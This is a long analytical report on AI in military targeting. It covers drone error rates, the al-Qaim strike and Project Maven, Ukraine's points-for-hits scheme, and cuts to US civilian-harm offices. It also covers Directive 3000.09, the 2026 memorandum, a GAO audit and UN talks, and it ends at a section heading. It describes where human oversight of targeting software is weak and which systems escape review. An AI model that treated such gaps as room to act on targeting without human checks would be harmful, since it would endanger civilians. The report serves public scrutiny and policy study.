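A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour that recognises its target from 300 metres away will reach it in about 11 seconds. Even an operator with a perfect video link would have to notice a mistake and intervene within that time. Without a link, the last chance to do so is before launch, possibly half an hour earlier, when nobody can know who will be standing beside the target.

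Drones running identical software are also more likely to make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose six drones approach a bus, and each has a 5 per cent chance of taking it for a military truck. If six pilots had the same error rate and made their mistakes independently, all six would attack about once in 64 million cases. Six copies of one program looking at nearly the same scene could all attack as often as once in 20. Both groups would average 0.3 wrong attacks, but with shared software those attacks would be concentrated in fewer incidents. A pilot who recognised the bus could also warn the others.

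A fault may then persist, because a drone without a radio sends back no video. Its makers might launch hundreds more before learning that the drones attack buses. Once they learn this, one software update can correct every drone that hasn't yet flown, which is much easier than retraining hundreds of pilots.

Uniformity makes testing easier as well, since what testers learn from one copy applies to the rest. If a drone makes no wrong attack in 300 realistic trials, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 1 per cent. At the Molniya-2's reported pace of 2,200 launches a month, a 1 per cent rate would still mean 22 wrong attacks a month. The trial result would also hold only for conditions like those tested, and the Patriot's later tests show how quickly performance can suffer in other conditions.

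A better argument for autonomy at this stage is that the task is narrow. Recognising a tank or a ship is far easier than judging whether a man in Gaza belongs to an armed group, and testers can check whether the drone got it right. Commanders can also confine the search to a stretch of trench or open sea where they expect no civilians, but a drone that loses satellite navigation and misidentifies the terrain may search the wrong place.

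Ramos opposes autonomous weapons in close ground combat but would accept them at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace. The Patriot cases complicate this position because both happened in the air. The airspace was dangerous because it held many friendly aircraft and the system identified them poorly. A better criterion would be how many people or vehicles the weapon might confuse with its target, whether on the ground or in the air.

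The International Committee of the Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons with no human involved, while some experts argue that they are safer, according to El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026). Hawley criticises the Patriot but supports a high degree of automation against a mass ballistic missile attack, because operators who tried to control every shot would be overwhelmed. In such an attack, people can die while the system waits for a human decision, and almost everything on a ballistic path is a genuine threat. Neither was true of the petrol station, which wasn't going to move, so a person could have watched it before deciding whether to attack.

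## Assessment: a student's death in Iraq and the record of AI use

The last stage of the targeting cycle, which US doctrine calls combat assessment, has to answer several questions. Suppose a missile has hit a warehouse that contains an enemy radar. Staff would ask:

- How badly did the missile damage the building and the radar?
- Can the radar still work, and can the enemy's air defences do without it?
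- Did the missile, its fuse and its warhead perform as expected?
- Did the attack harm civilians or their property?
- Should forces strike again?

AI helps mainly with the first question. Change-detection software lines up images from before and after the attack, allows for differences in angle and shadow, and marks what has changed. A trained model may then grade the damage. It can miss a gutted interior when the roof has only a small hole, or grade a working radar as destroyed because the yard around it is blackened. If the model wrongly grades the radar as intact, a second missile may arrive while rescuers are at the site. If it wrongly grades the radar as destroyed, pilots may fly within range of it.

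Overhead images reveal much less about people than about buildings. They can show that a roof has collapsed, but usually not who was under it. Investigators learn that from relatives, hospitals, local reporters and visits to the site, which take far longer than comparing two photographs. A command that relies on software for assessment could therefore record damage to buildings in detail but have almost no record of the people killed.

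That would affect every earlier stage, because assessment is the only feedback on whether the earlier outputs were right. If nobody discovers that a strike killed the wrong man, the analyst who confirmed his identity and the developers of the software that nominated him as a target will believe they succeeded.

### The strike at al-Qaim

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack that killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. One strike destroyed a parked car in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim. The blast killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who had just stepped out of his home after hearing noise overhead. His brother Anmar told reporters that it took two days to gather his remains.

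Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) and The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) report the results of a joint investigation and suggest that al-Rawi is the first civilian whose death in an AI-assisted strike a military has acknowledged. That description combines statements that different officials made at different times.

| Date | Who | What they acknowledged |
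|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command | Project Maven's algorithms had helped identify that night's targets |
| Late 2024 | US military, in a civilian-harm report | The strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians |
| January 2025 | A US Air Force general, in a letter to the family | Condolences for al-Rawi's death, with no explicit acceptance of responsibility |
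| July 2025 | Department of Defense | The strike had killed one civilian, an adult man |

The military has acknowledged the death, and Moore acknowledged the use of AI that night, but no official has said AI helped select the target of this strike. Moore told Bloomberg that computer vision was identifying "where there might be threats", which could mean Maven contributed to some targets and not others. The reports also don't explain why the official count fell from two deaths to one.

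According to Airwars' file on the incident, most sources said that Al-Rawi belonged to no armed group, but one Facebook post listed him among the dead of a militia brigade. The file therefore includes him only in its maximum count of civilian deaths. A reviewer looking for a reason to call him a combatant could have used that post, but the US military accepted that he was a civilian.

If AI did contribute to the strike, its output may still have been correct. Central Command says it found no errors in how the target was vetted or civilian harm was estimated. Maven could have correctly marked a militia site or vehicle, and al-Rawi could have walked into the blast area seconds before impact. Maven could also have marked the wrong car. The published evidence doesn't establish what the missile was aimed at, so it can't distinguish a plain error from overtrust or from a correct detection that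 people used badly.

### What Central Command said about AI

The claim that the US military can't tell whether it used AI in particular strikes comes from a spokesperson's answers to this investigation. Asked whether AI had caused the error, the spokesperson first said an internal inquiry had found "no indication that AI was used at any point". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of the 85 Moore described.

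Those words concern one strike, but Airwars generalized them to say that the military cannot know whether specific strikes used AI. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, went further and attributed to the Pentagon the view that it could not determine AI's role in the 2024 Iraq strikes at all. The general claim may be true, but the quotation doesn't prove it.

Even the narrow statement is strange, because the command announced that it had hit more than 85 targets that night and presumably has a list of them. The spokesperson may have meant that nobody could tell which targets Maven had helped to find.

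The two answers can both be true if investigators never looked for AI. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments and reports that they cover whether civilians were harmed, but not the technology used to choose the target. Such an inquiry would find "no indication" of AI whether or not analysts had used it.

Jessica Dorsey, who studies the law of AI warfare at Utrecht University, infers from the reply that the military isn't keeping records that would let it trace the intelligence behind a strike. It is also possible that the records exist in Maven or in an intelligence agency's files, but neither the inquiry nor the press office consulted them. Either way, the person answering for al-Rawi's death could not say what the software had contributed.

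### When a wrong strike counts as a success

Suppose software nominates 100 people as combatants, strikes kill all of them, and 20 were civilians. Reviewers confirm that 40 were combatants and 5 were civilians, but can't establish who the other 55 were. The share of civilians they report depends heavily on how they record those 55.

| | Combatants | Civilians | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 80 | 20 | – |
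| Record that counts unresolved cases as combatants | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Record that leaves them unresolved | 40 | 5 | 55 |

Under the first rule, the software appears 95 per cent accurate when the real figure is 80. The other rule gives a less satisfying answer, that between 40 and 95 per cent of the nominations were right, but that range reflects how little the reviewers know.

The damage grows if developers use the first record as training data. It contains 15 civilians labelled as combatants, and a model trained on it will give higher scores to people who resemble them, perhaps because they have the same employer or often change phones. More such people then become targets, and each unexamined death adds another false example, so the model would get worse as the data grew. The record also contains no verdicts on people whom the software never nominated, so developers can't use it to find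 the combatants the software missed.

No public evidence shows that developers have retrained Maven or Lavender on strike verdicts in this way. But an inflated record can do harm even without retraining, because a commander who believes the software is right 95 per cent of the time has a reason to shorten the human check.

A strike that nobody investigates stays on file as a success, even without a rule that the dead are combatants. Admiral Cooper of Central Command said in May 2026 that he knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions used against Iran, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). He added that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents of civilian harm in the same war.

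The 2025 campaign in Yemen shows which errors are likely to enter the official record. According to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026), the Pentagon accepted 80 deaths at a port, 68 at a detention centre and five at a house in Sanaa in its annual report to Congress. Airwars counted at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents. The Pentagon accepted about two-thirds as many deaths as Airwars had counted, but only a tenth as many incidents. Airwars had referred all three accepted incidents to the military.

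A strike that kills a misidentified man and his brother is much easier to overlook than one that kills 80 people, and it is the kind of error that a system for nominating individuals would produce. Feedback from outsiders helps, but the military doesn't always complete its own part. For example, it never released the second review of the Barisha strike.

### Ukraine's points for confirmed hits

Ukraine has nearly the opposite problem. It records its drone strikes in great detail. Under a scheme called Army of Drones Bonus, or e-Points, units earn points for hits confirmed by the recordings and spend them on equipment.

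According to Averre (2026), in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*, troops upload video of a strike to DELTA, the armed forces' battle-management software, and specialists at Brave1, a government defence-technology programme, verify it. The unit can then order drones, ground robots or jamming equipment from Brave1's online market. Mukhina (2026), writing for Euromaidan Press, puts the market's total orders at more than $2 billion.

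The defence ministry sets the point values and changes them as the war changes. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* lists 12 points for killing an infantryman and 8 for wounding one. In August 2025 a soldier told a columnist for The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that a tank earned 8 points and a drone pilot 25. The following month the ministry doubled the points for hitting infantry because Russia was attacking in small groups on foot.

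Laichter (2026) reports the newest change in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*. From December, short-range air-defence units earn five times as many points for hitting a Russian jet-powered attack drone as for hitting a propeller-driven Shahed.

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people are rewarded for it. How far it applies here depends on the target. An intercepted attack drone is very nearly what the ministry wants, since it can no longer hit a city. A dead infantryman, however, is a proxy for holding the front, and a unit could earn many points by killing soldiers who threaten nothing important while a more urgent target worth fewer points gets through.

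Crews also earn points for what a camera can record. A drone crew that spends a night watching a road and warns the infantry of an attack may save more lives than one that films three hits. The ministry says that Ukrainian drones hit more than 2 million targets in 2026, and that the monthly total rose from about 105,800 in January to 257,264 in October. But a hit need not destroy anything, and Averre notes that it only means a drone struck its intended target. Two crews that hit the same damaged truck could both have genuine videos.

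The gap between 8 and 12 points is more troubling because it gives a crew a reason to attack a wounded man again. International humanitarian law protects soldiers too badly wounded to fight, provided they stop fighting and don't try to escape. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) opens with a Russian soldier who sees a drone almost upon him, throws up his hands and starts to run before the video cuts out. A verifier can confirm the hit from such footage, but may not be able to tell panic from surrender. These sources don't show that the points have caused unlawful killings. Investigators could check by comparing how often crews struck wounded soldiers before and after the ministry changed the point values.

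The archive is likely to be incomplete in another way. Crews have much more reason to upload a successful attack on a tank than a mistaken one on a farmer's van. This matters for AI because DELTA supplied most of the annotated images in Avengers Labs, the platform on which Ukraine and its allies train target-recognition systems. The labels may be good, since an annotator can recognize a tank in a picture. But if crews leave out their mistakes, the archive, like the Gospel's training data, will have too few examples of what not to attack.

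The scheme's defenders have good arguments. According to Military Times (2026), the ministry says that recording each strike lets it verify results and assess performance. Laichter adds that the scheme combines central priorities with local knowledge, because Kyiv can raise the reward for countering a threat while commanders choose equipment that suits their crews. Manufacturers can also see how their products perform in combat. A March 2026 change offers extra points for new ways of using drones, partly to spread tactics that work. For an army short of equipment, sending more of it to units with proven results is better than relying on their commanders' claims.

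Hehir, who works on military AI at the Future of Life Institute, objects to interfaces that resemble video games and to points that earn battalions more weapons. She argues that they encourage killing and that "minimal human involvement" is part of the design. Her concern about encouraging killing fits Ukraine's scheme better than her concern about human involvement, since people upload the videos and other people check them. Ukraine could keep most of the benefits and reduce the risk by awarding as many points for a wounded soldier as for a dead one, auditing a random sample of complete flights, and deducting points when a crew conceals a mistake.

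### Records that would make errors traceable

Ukraine's archive shows that an army can keep a record of individual strikes during a large war. To trace an AI error, the record would have to start earlier than the video of the hit. The simplest step is to give each target one identification number that stays with it from the first detection to the final verdict. Investigators could then connect a death to:

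- the software and version involved, its exact output, its score and the threshold in force
- the sources behind that output, with the date of each observation
- the person who checked it, the time they spent, and any independent evidence they used
- the verdict after the strike, including "unresolved", and the evidence for it

The records should also cover targets that staff rejected, so that developers can train on those too.

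An investigator needs to know what the software contributed, for instance whether it found the car or only sorted the photographs in which an analyst found it. A yes-or-no record of AI use would be of little help. Airwars reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now puts a standard disclosure on intelligence products that AI generates, and that its then director wanted to use AI "for everything". If that happened, every file would be marked "yes".

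Much of this information probably exists already, because software such as Maven can log what its users see and click. It is harder to keep the logs, connect them to the target and make civilian-harm investigators look at them. The military can keep these records even if secrecy is a reason to restrict who reads them.

### The decline of the US civilian-harm offices

The Pentagon was building part of such a system. Its 2022 action plan on civilian harm listed 133 actions, including setting up a shared database and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for research and training. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the department had mostly completed 7 of the plan's 11 objectives by February 2025. The database was due to enter service that October.

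Then the acting policy chief and the Army secretary proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the centre. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced no decision, but the Army stopped funding the database and many staff left or moved to other jobs. By the end of September 2025, the department had not fully carried out any of the 11 objectives. The law still requires a working centre and a policy on civilian casualties, and the Inspector General warned that the Pentagon may not be complying. The Joint Staff disputed several findings, and the Pentagon's policy chief rejected the call for a plan to ensure compliance.

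The centre shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that civilian-protection staff across the military fell from nearly 200 to about two dozen. Central Command had 16 and said it needed at least nine, but had one when the Iran war began. Its leaders had warned in a memo that cutting the programme would increase the risk of "target misidentification".

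Defense One correctly says that every commander Hegseth polled rejected abolition, but nine of them chose a 65 per cent staff cut, the mildest of the three options. The programme already had problems before the cuts, which the Inspector General blames on slow hiring and a steering committee that didn't name the offices responsible for each action until December 2024. The cuts also can't explain the missing answer about AI at al-Qaim, because the strike happened a year earlier. The database would have standardised reports of civilian harm, but it might not have recorded what Maven contributed.

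In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff. As of late August, Defense One had reported only that a partial revival could come soon. Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States sent no delegation to talks at NATO headquarters in September on protecting civilians, although it had co-founded the group that met there.

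The centre has developed an AI assistant that helps staff analyse the civilian surroundings of military operations. The Intercept reports that in an Army exercise the assistant cut the time needed to produce an assessment by 97 per cent, which would reduce ten hours of work to 18 minutes. That could be valuable to a team of nine, but the figure measures only speed. To learn whether the assessments are right, the Army would have to compare them with what investigators find on the ground.

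## Which stages the rules cover: Directive 3000.09 and its revision

The Pentagon's best-known rules on military AI, Directive 3000.09, deal mainly with the weapon itself, but the main mistakes at Minab and in Gaza happened before anyone launched a weapon. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, and the department revised it in January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision within 90 days.

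### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sorts weapons by who selects the target:

- An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets by itself once activated.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system does the same, but an operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

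This definition doesn't depend on how advanced the software is. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and attack enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, so it was arguably an autonomous weapon, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). A far more capable missile is semi-autonomous if a person chose its target.

Hardware alone often doesn't determine whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous. Anduril markets its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", who can interrupt an attack. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which would make the drones semi-autonomous in use. The Turkish company STM likewise says that a person carries out strikes with its Kargu-2 drone. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously in Libya, where a 2021 UN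 report described attacks without a data link, but STM disputes their conclusion.

The directive's definition of a "specific target group" expressly excludes general classes and specific types of target, including a particular model of tank. Under US policy, a drone sent to attack any tank of one model that it finds is therefore an autonomous weapon. Just Security infers from the directive's examples, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, that "any armored vehicle" might be too broad, but the definition already excludes such general classes explicitly.

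The article's harder case does expose a gap. A drone swarm sets out to attack a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before it arrives. At 30 kilometres an hour, they could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where they were spotted, an area of about 314 square kilometres that may also contain other tanks, tractors and buses. If the drones search that area for individual tanks, it is hard to argue that an operator selected them.

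Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon that can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended to break off or get input from an operator. A commander who set a very wide area at the start would still satisfy that rule.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that people can exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without controlling it manually. A commander who sends a drone to look for warships in a closed stretch of sea might meet the standard without seeing each target.

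Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. A Pentagon official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The 2023 text does not require this, and its first definition describes a weapon that needs no operator after activation. The Congressional Research Service states that US policy does not prohibit such weapons.

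The US government chose the flexible word "appropriate" on purpose. It argued in a 2018 paper that the appropriate level of judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. This flexibility is reasonable, since a rule requiring a person to approve every shot could disable missile defence during a mass attack. But it makes the standard hard to enforce. An inspector can't tell from it whether 20 seconds is enough time to check a target, or whether the person checking needs a second source. The Pentagon could keep the flexible standard and still set a minimum checking time and number of independent sources for each system it approves.

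### Tests, senior review and exemptions

The directive's testing rules are more concrete, and they are sensible precautions against distribution shift. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and must confirm that they can quickly reprogram any AI on new data. After fielding, the responsible service must watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that require more tests. When snow caused Maven's detectors to fail in Ukraine, retraining on new images fixed the problem, but the directive would not have required retraining for software that isn't part of a weapon.

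The directive also defines failure broadly enough to include overtrust. Its list of causes includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines, as well as coding errors, jamming and decoys. It requires displays to be easy for trained operators to understand and to show which actions the system will perform by itself.

Autonomous weapons need an additional senior review. The Pentagon's policy chief, its research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. The group must approve it again before fielding, with the acquisition chief in place of the research chief. Reviewers must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. Any substantial later change to the algorithms, mission, environment or set of targets requires a new review.

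Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

1. semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
2. operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or mass attacks, if they engage only materiel (equipment rather than people)
3. operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, with the same limit
4. autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel

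Exempt weapons must still pass the ordinary tests and legal reviews. The second exemption appears to cover the Patriot's automatic mode, in which crews shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. Both aircraft counted as materiel but had people aboard, so limiting the exemption to materiel does not remove the danger to human life.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. An earlier act requires yearly reports to the defence committees through 2029 on lethal autonomous weapons that the United States has approved and deployed.

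### The directive and the six stages

The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, or autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". It also excludes munitions that an operator steers by hand, so it probably would not cover an American version of Ukraine's fibre-optic drones.

| Stage | Does the directive apply? | Is senior review required? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Not to an unarmed drone or a separate image detector, but yes to a detector inside a weapon | Only if the detector is part of an autonomous weapon |
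| Fusion | Not to separate software | No |
| Target nomination | Probably not to separate software | No, if an operator selects the target |
| Decision support | Probably not to separate software | No, if an operator selects the target |
| Guidance | Yes, except for munitions steered by hand | Yes for autonomous weapons, apart from the exemptions |
| Assessment | Not to separate software, though testers collect data on fielded weapons | No |

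Nomination software falls outside the senior review for two reasons. The first is that it probably isn't a weapon system. The directive relies on the Pentagon's official dictionary for that term, which it defines as a combination of weapons and the related equipment they need to function. Aircraft can attack without Maven, and much of Maven's work involves no weapon, though a lawyer could argue that it is related equipment when staff use it to send a target to an aircraft.

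Even if the Pentagon accepted that argument, the second reason would remain. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly includes software that identifies potential targets, cues them to an operator and prioritises the selected ones, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select each target. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review.

Suppose software proposes a building, an officer approves it and a missile flies to its coordinates. Because the officer approved the target, the officer counts as having selected it, so neither the software nor the missile needs senior review. This is true whether the officer spent five hours or 20 seconds on the file. The directive requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to use appropriate care, but the exemption doesn't depend on evidence that they did.

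The same reasoning could apply to a chain of connected systems. An unarmed drone might find a truck, separate software might select it, and a missile might attack it. If no person selects the truck, the chain as a whole is autonomous in the directive's sense and should need senior review. But a program office that assessed each component separately might conclude that none was an autonomous weapon. A Just Security article raises a related doubt about "agentic warfare", Scale AI's term for AI agents that plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. It suggests that autonomy may come to lie less in the individual weapon than in the network around it.

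Some of the senior reviewers' questions would suit nomination software well. Before a system is fielded, they must verify that someone will monitor changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use". At Minab, monitoring data inputs might have drawn attention to the old target database. A substantially different set of targets also requires a new review, a rule that could have applied to a system like Lavender when officers lowered its threshold. But reviewers examine a system's design and plans, not each record it uses, so a thorough review could still have missed one building's outdated record.

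The directive's central safety term, "unintended engagement," also fits nomination errors poorly. It means the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. If the UN mission is right, planners intended to hit the school building but were wrong about what it was. A broad reading would count the strike as unintended because the pupils were not the intended victims, but a test of the missile alone would record an accurate hit.

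### The 2026 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires a revision of the directive within 90 days and a review of it every year. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline for the revision at 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. By law, the defence secretary has 30 days after any change to the directive to describe and explain it to the congressional defence committees.

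The memorandum is very general about what to change. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and must follow the memorandum's wider policy. That policy directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, which could justify a shorter senior review or more exemptions. It also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, which could justify more testing.

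Three of those terms correspond fairly closely to different kinds of failure. Reliability means performing as required under given conditions, so an unreliable system makes plain errors. Robustness includes performing outside the intended conditions, so a system without it may fail under distribution shift. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, and a lack of it could lead to misalignment. None of the four terms covers people trusting software too much, though the memorandum separately orders a curriculum on the capabilities and limits of AI.

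Another part of the memorandum may affect nomination software more. Within the same 90 days, officials were to issue a policy on AI in national security systems generally, which could cover software outside the directive. The memorandum also rescinded the Biden administration's earlier memorandum on AI in national security and its related guidance. A classified annex was also due, so the public may never see some of the new rules.

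The memorandum does not by itself remove any specific safeguard on autonomous weapons, because it leaves the wording of the new directive to the Pentagon. EPIC, a privacy group, regards the memorandum as a removal of guardrails and calls its references to constitutional rights "lip service". That worry is fair when applied to the memorandum's emphasis on speed.

### Gallego, Horowitz and the bills in Congress

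Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in June to ask what was going into the update. He told NOTUS that he feared the Pentagon would make policy too quickly to think through the consequences. He also argued that taking people out of the kill chain makes it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war, an objection that would apply even if the software made no mistakes.

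Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the West Point experiment, worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official. He is less worried about the update because he expects the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. He has a point about weapons, since soldiers want missiles that don't hit their own side. But that self-interest gives less direct protection against errors in a nomination system, because they harm people other than its users. Horowitz does want Congress to write the central role of humans in decisions to use force into law.

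The Senate's draft defence authorisation bill, as it stood in June, would go some way towards that. It would forbid the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, and from using it to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The second ban matters more for nomination and decision support because it applies to planning, whether or not the software counts as a weapon. But NOTUS points out that the bill doesn't define that judgment, so it would extend the directive's vague standard to more stages without making it clearer.

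Other provisions would write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and make the Pentagon report incidents and share details of its safety tests with Congress. A law is harder to weaken than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself. A Senate bill defines the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI as those "in effect on January 1, 2025", so the department could not change the law's meaning by amending the principles later.

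Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, thinks any policy could be out of date within six months and must account for what adversaries are doing. That is a good argument against writing technical details into law, but a weaker one against requirements to keep records, check a second source or report incidents, since these don't depend on which model the Pentagon uses.

### The October audit

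Outside the directive, the Pentagon relies heavily on a policy called Responsible AI, meant to put its ethical principles into practice. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined the policy in October 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the department had 378 uses of AI as of February.

The auditors surveyed ten officials, each working on a different project. Some of the projects identify targets automatically. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the policy's basic tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

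Ten projects are too few to represent all 378, and some were at an early stage. An official who reports a risk may be running a better project than one who hasn't looked for any. The answers about monitoring are the most worrying, because without monitoring, people may not notice when a detector is used on unfamiliar terrain or a database goes out of date.

Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. As of February, the division that helps staff apply them had filled three of its ten authorised positions, and the Pentagon was unlikely to hire more. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to fix the staffing problem and clarify who oversees the policy, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

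Understaffing also affects weapons that the directive does cover, because the directive requires their AI to comply with the ethical principles and the Responsible AI strategy. Hegseth puts speed first, and said in a January speech that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That may be right for software that drafts memos, where a person can easily correct a bad result, but imperfect alignment in software that puts people on a target list can cause deaths, which can't be corrected later.

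### How far the rules should reach

The Washington think tank CSIS would treat software that selects targets as a weapon system, which would bring it under the directive's rules on testing, displays and training. Software that only suggests targets to an operator would still be exempt from senior review because it would count as semi-autonomous. To bring such software under review, the Pentagon would also have to narrow the exemption, for example by requiring senior review of any system that nominates individual people for lethal attack.

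The Just Security article recommends clearer definitions rather than an overhaul. It says the Pentagon should specify how tightly an operator must define a target group and where AI agents belong. Clearer wording would help in the case of the scattered tanks. But the wording on cueing is already fairly clear, and it puts nomination software in the exempt category. If that software shouldn't be exempt, the Pentagon has to change the rule itself.

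Taking all 378 uses of AI through both reviews could cause long delays. Senior officials would have to complete 756 reviews, which would take about three years at one per working day, and frequent software updates could mean repeating many of them. But most of the 378 uses probably have nothing to do with selecting targets, so a rule limited to nomination software would need far fewer reviews. The Pentagon could also require new tests for ordinary updates and reserve senior review for first use and major changes, such as a lower threshold for naming people.

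In a 2025 study of military targeting, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) compared autonomous weapons with decision-support systems. An autonomous weapon applies force at one point in the cycle, while decision-support software can shape many earlier decisions. A faulty autonomous weapon can attack before anyone can intervene. Faulty decision support gives a person a chance to intervene, but it can pass the same mistake to many officers and many weapons.

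Rules written for one kind of system would therefore work badly for the other. A nomination system needs dated sources, a record of its threshold, and regular checks on whether the people it names are lawful targets, rather than a control that stops a missile in flight. The directive's requirement that relevant personnel be able to audit a weapon's data sources would be a good starting point.

### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

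Software that escapes the directive does not escape the law. International humanitarian law applies to attacks however the attacker chose the target, and it imposes three main duties:

- Distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians who are directly taking part in the fighting, and military objects.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if commanders expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage.
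- Precaution requires forces to take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify targets.

The legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo argue that decision-support systems affect how forces carry out these duties, even though a person formally decides. A nomination score affects distinction by influencing whom an officer takes for a combatant. An estimate that a district is nearly empty affects whether an officer judges an attack proportionate. If the software generates targets faster than staff can verify them, forces are less able to meet the duty of precaution.

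Their argument is persuasive because each duty depends on what the commander believes about the target. But software can also make the duties easier to meet. Commanders only have to take feasible precautions, and a quick software search of recent images for schools may be feasible when a manual search isn't. As such tools spread, commands will find it harder to argue that they couldn't have checked.

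In practice, however, lawyers usually apply these duties to particular attacks, and judge commanders by the information reasonably available to them. The directive requires tests and a legal review before a weapon reaches the field. Software that the directive does not cover could influence thousands of decisions before a court or an inquiry examined one of them.

### Anthropic's limits on Claude

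A supplier can try to fill gaps in government rules through its contracts. In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over several issues, including whether Claude could be used in fully autonomous weapons. Under the directive's definitions, a ban on such weapons work would not have affected the use of Claude in Maven, where a person approves the targets.

The administration is now trying to prevent suppliers from imposing such limits. According to GAO, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for models free from usage policies that could restrict lawful military applications. NSPM-11 adds that no company may have the power to block or disable an AI system that forces depend on. The armed forces have a legitimate interest in tools that a supplier can't switch off during a war, and elected governments are better placed than companies to set rules for the use of force. But if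 companies can't set limits, the government's rules matter more, and those rules barely cover the software that chooses targets.

### The UN talks

Countries have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organisations have called for a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States doesn't support one, and argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting could hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians.

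A formal group of government experts was still discussing a draft text in 2025. The UN had hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but Just Security reported in July 2025 that progress had been modest, partly because countries disagree about how to define the weapons. The group also works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

These negotiations are about weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Unless the drafters widen the scope, even a binding treaty could leave out a system that lists thousands of people as targets but needs an officer to approve each one. The political declaration on military AI that nearly 60 countries have endorsed has a wider scope but isn't binding.

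## How an error passes from one stage to the next

Under Directive 3000.09, reviewers examine one weapon at a time, so they can miss mistakes that arise between systems. A translation program, a scoring program and an image detector could each pass its own tests and still produce a wrong strike together, because each works on the output of the one before. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive report that Airwars released with the AI Now Institute in July 2026, follows this process through a fictional attack.

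### Christo and the community centre

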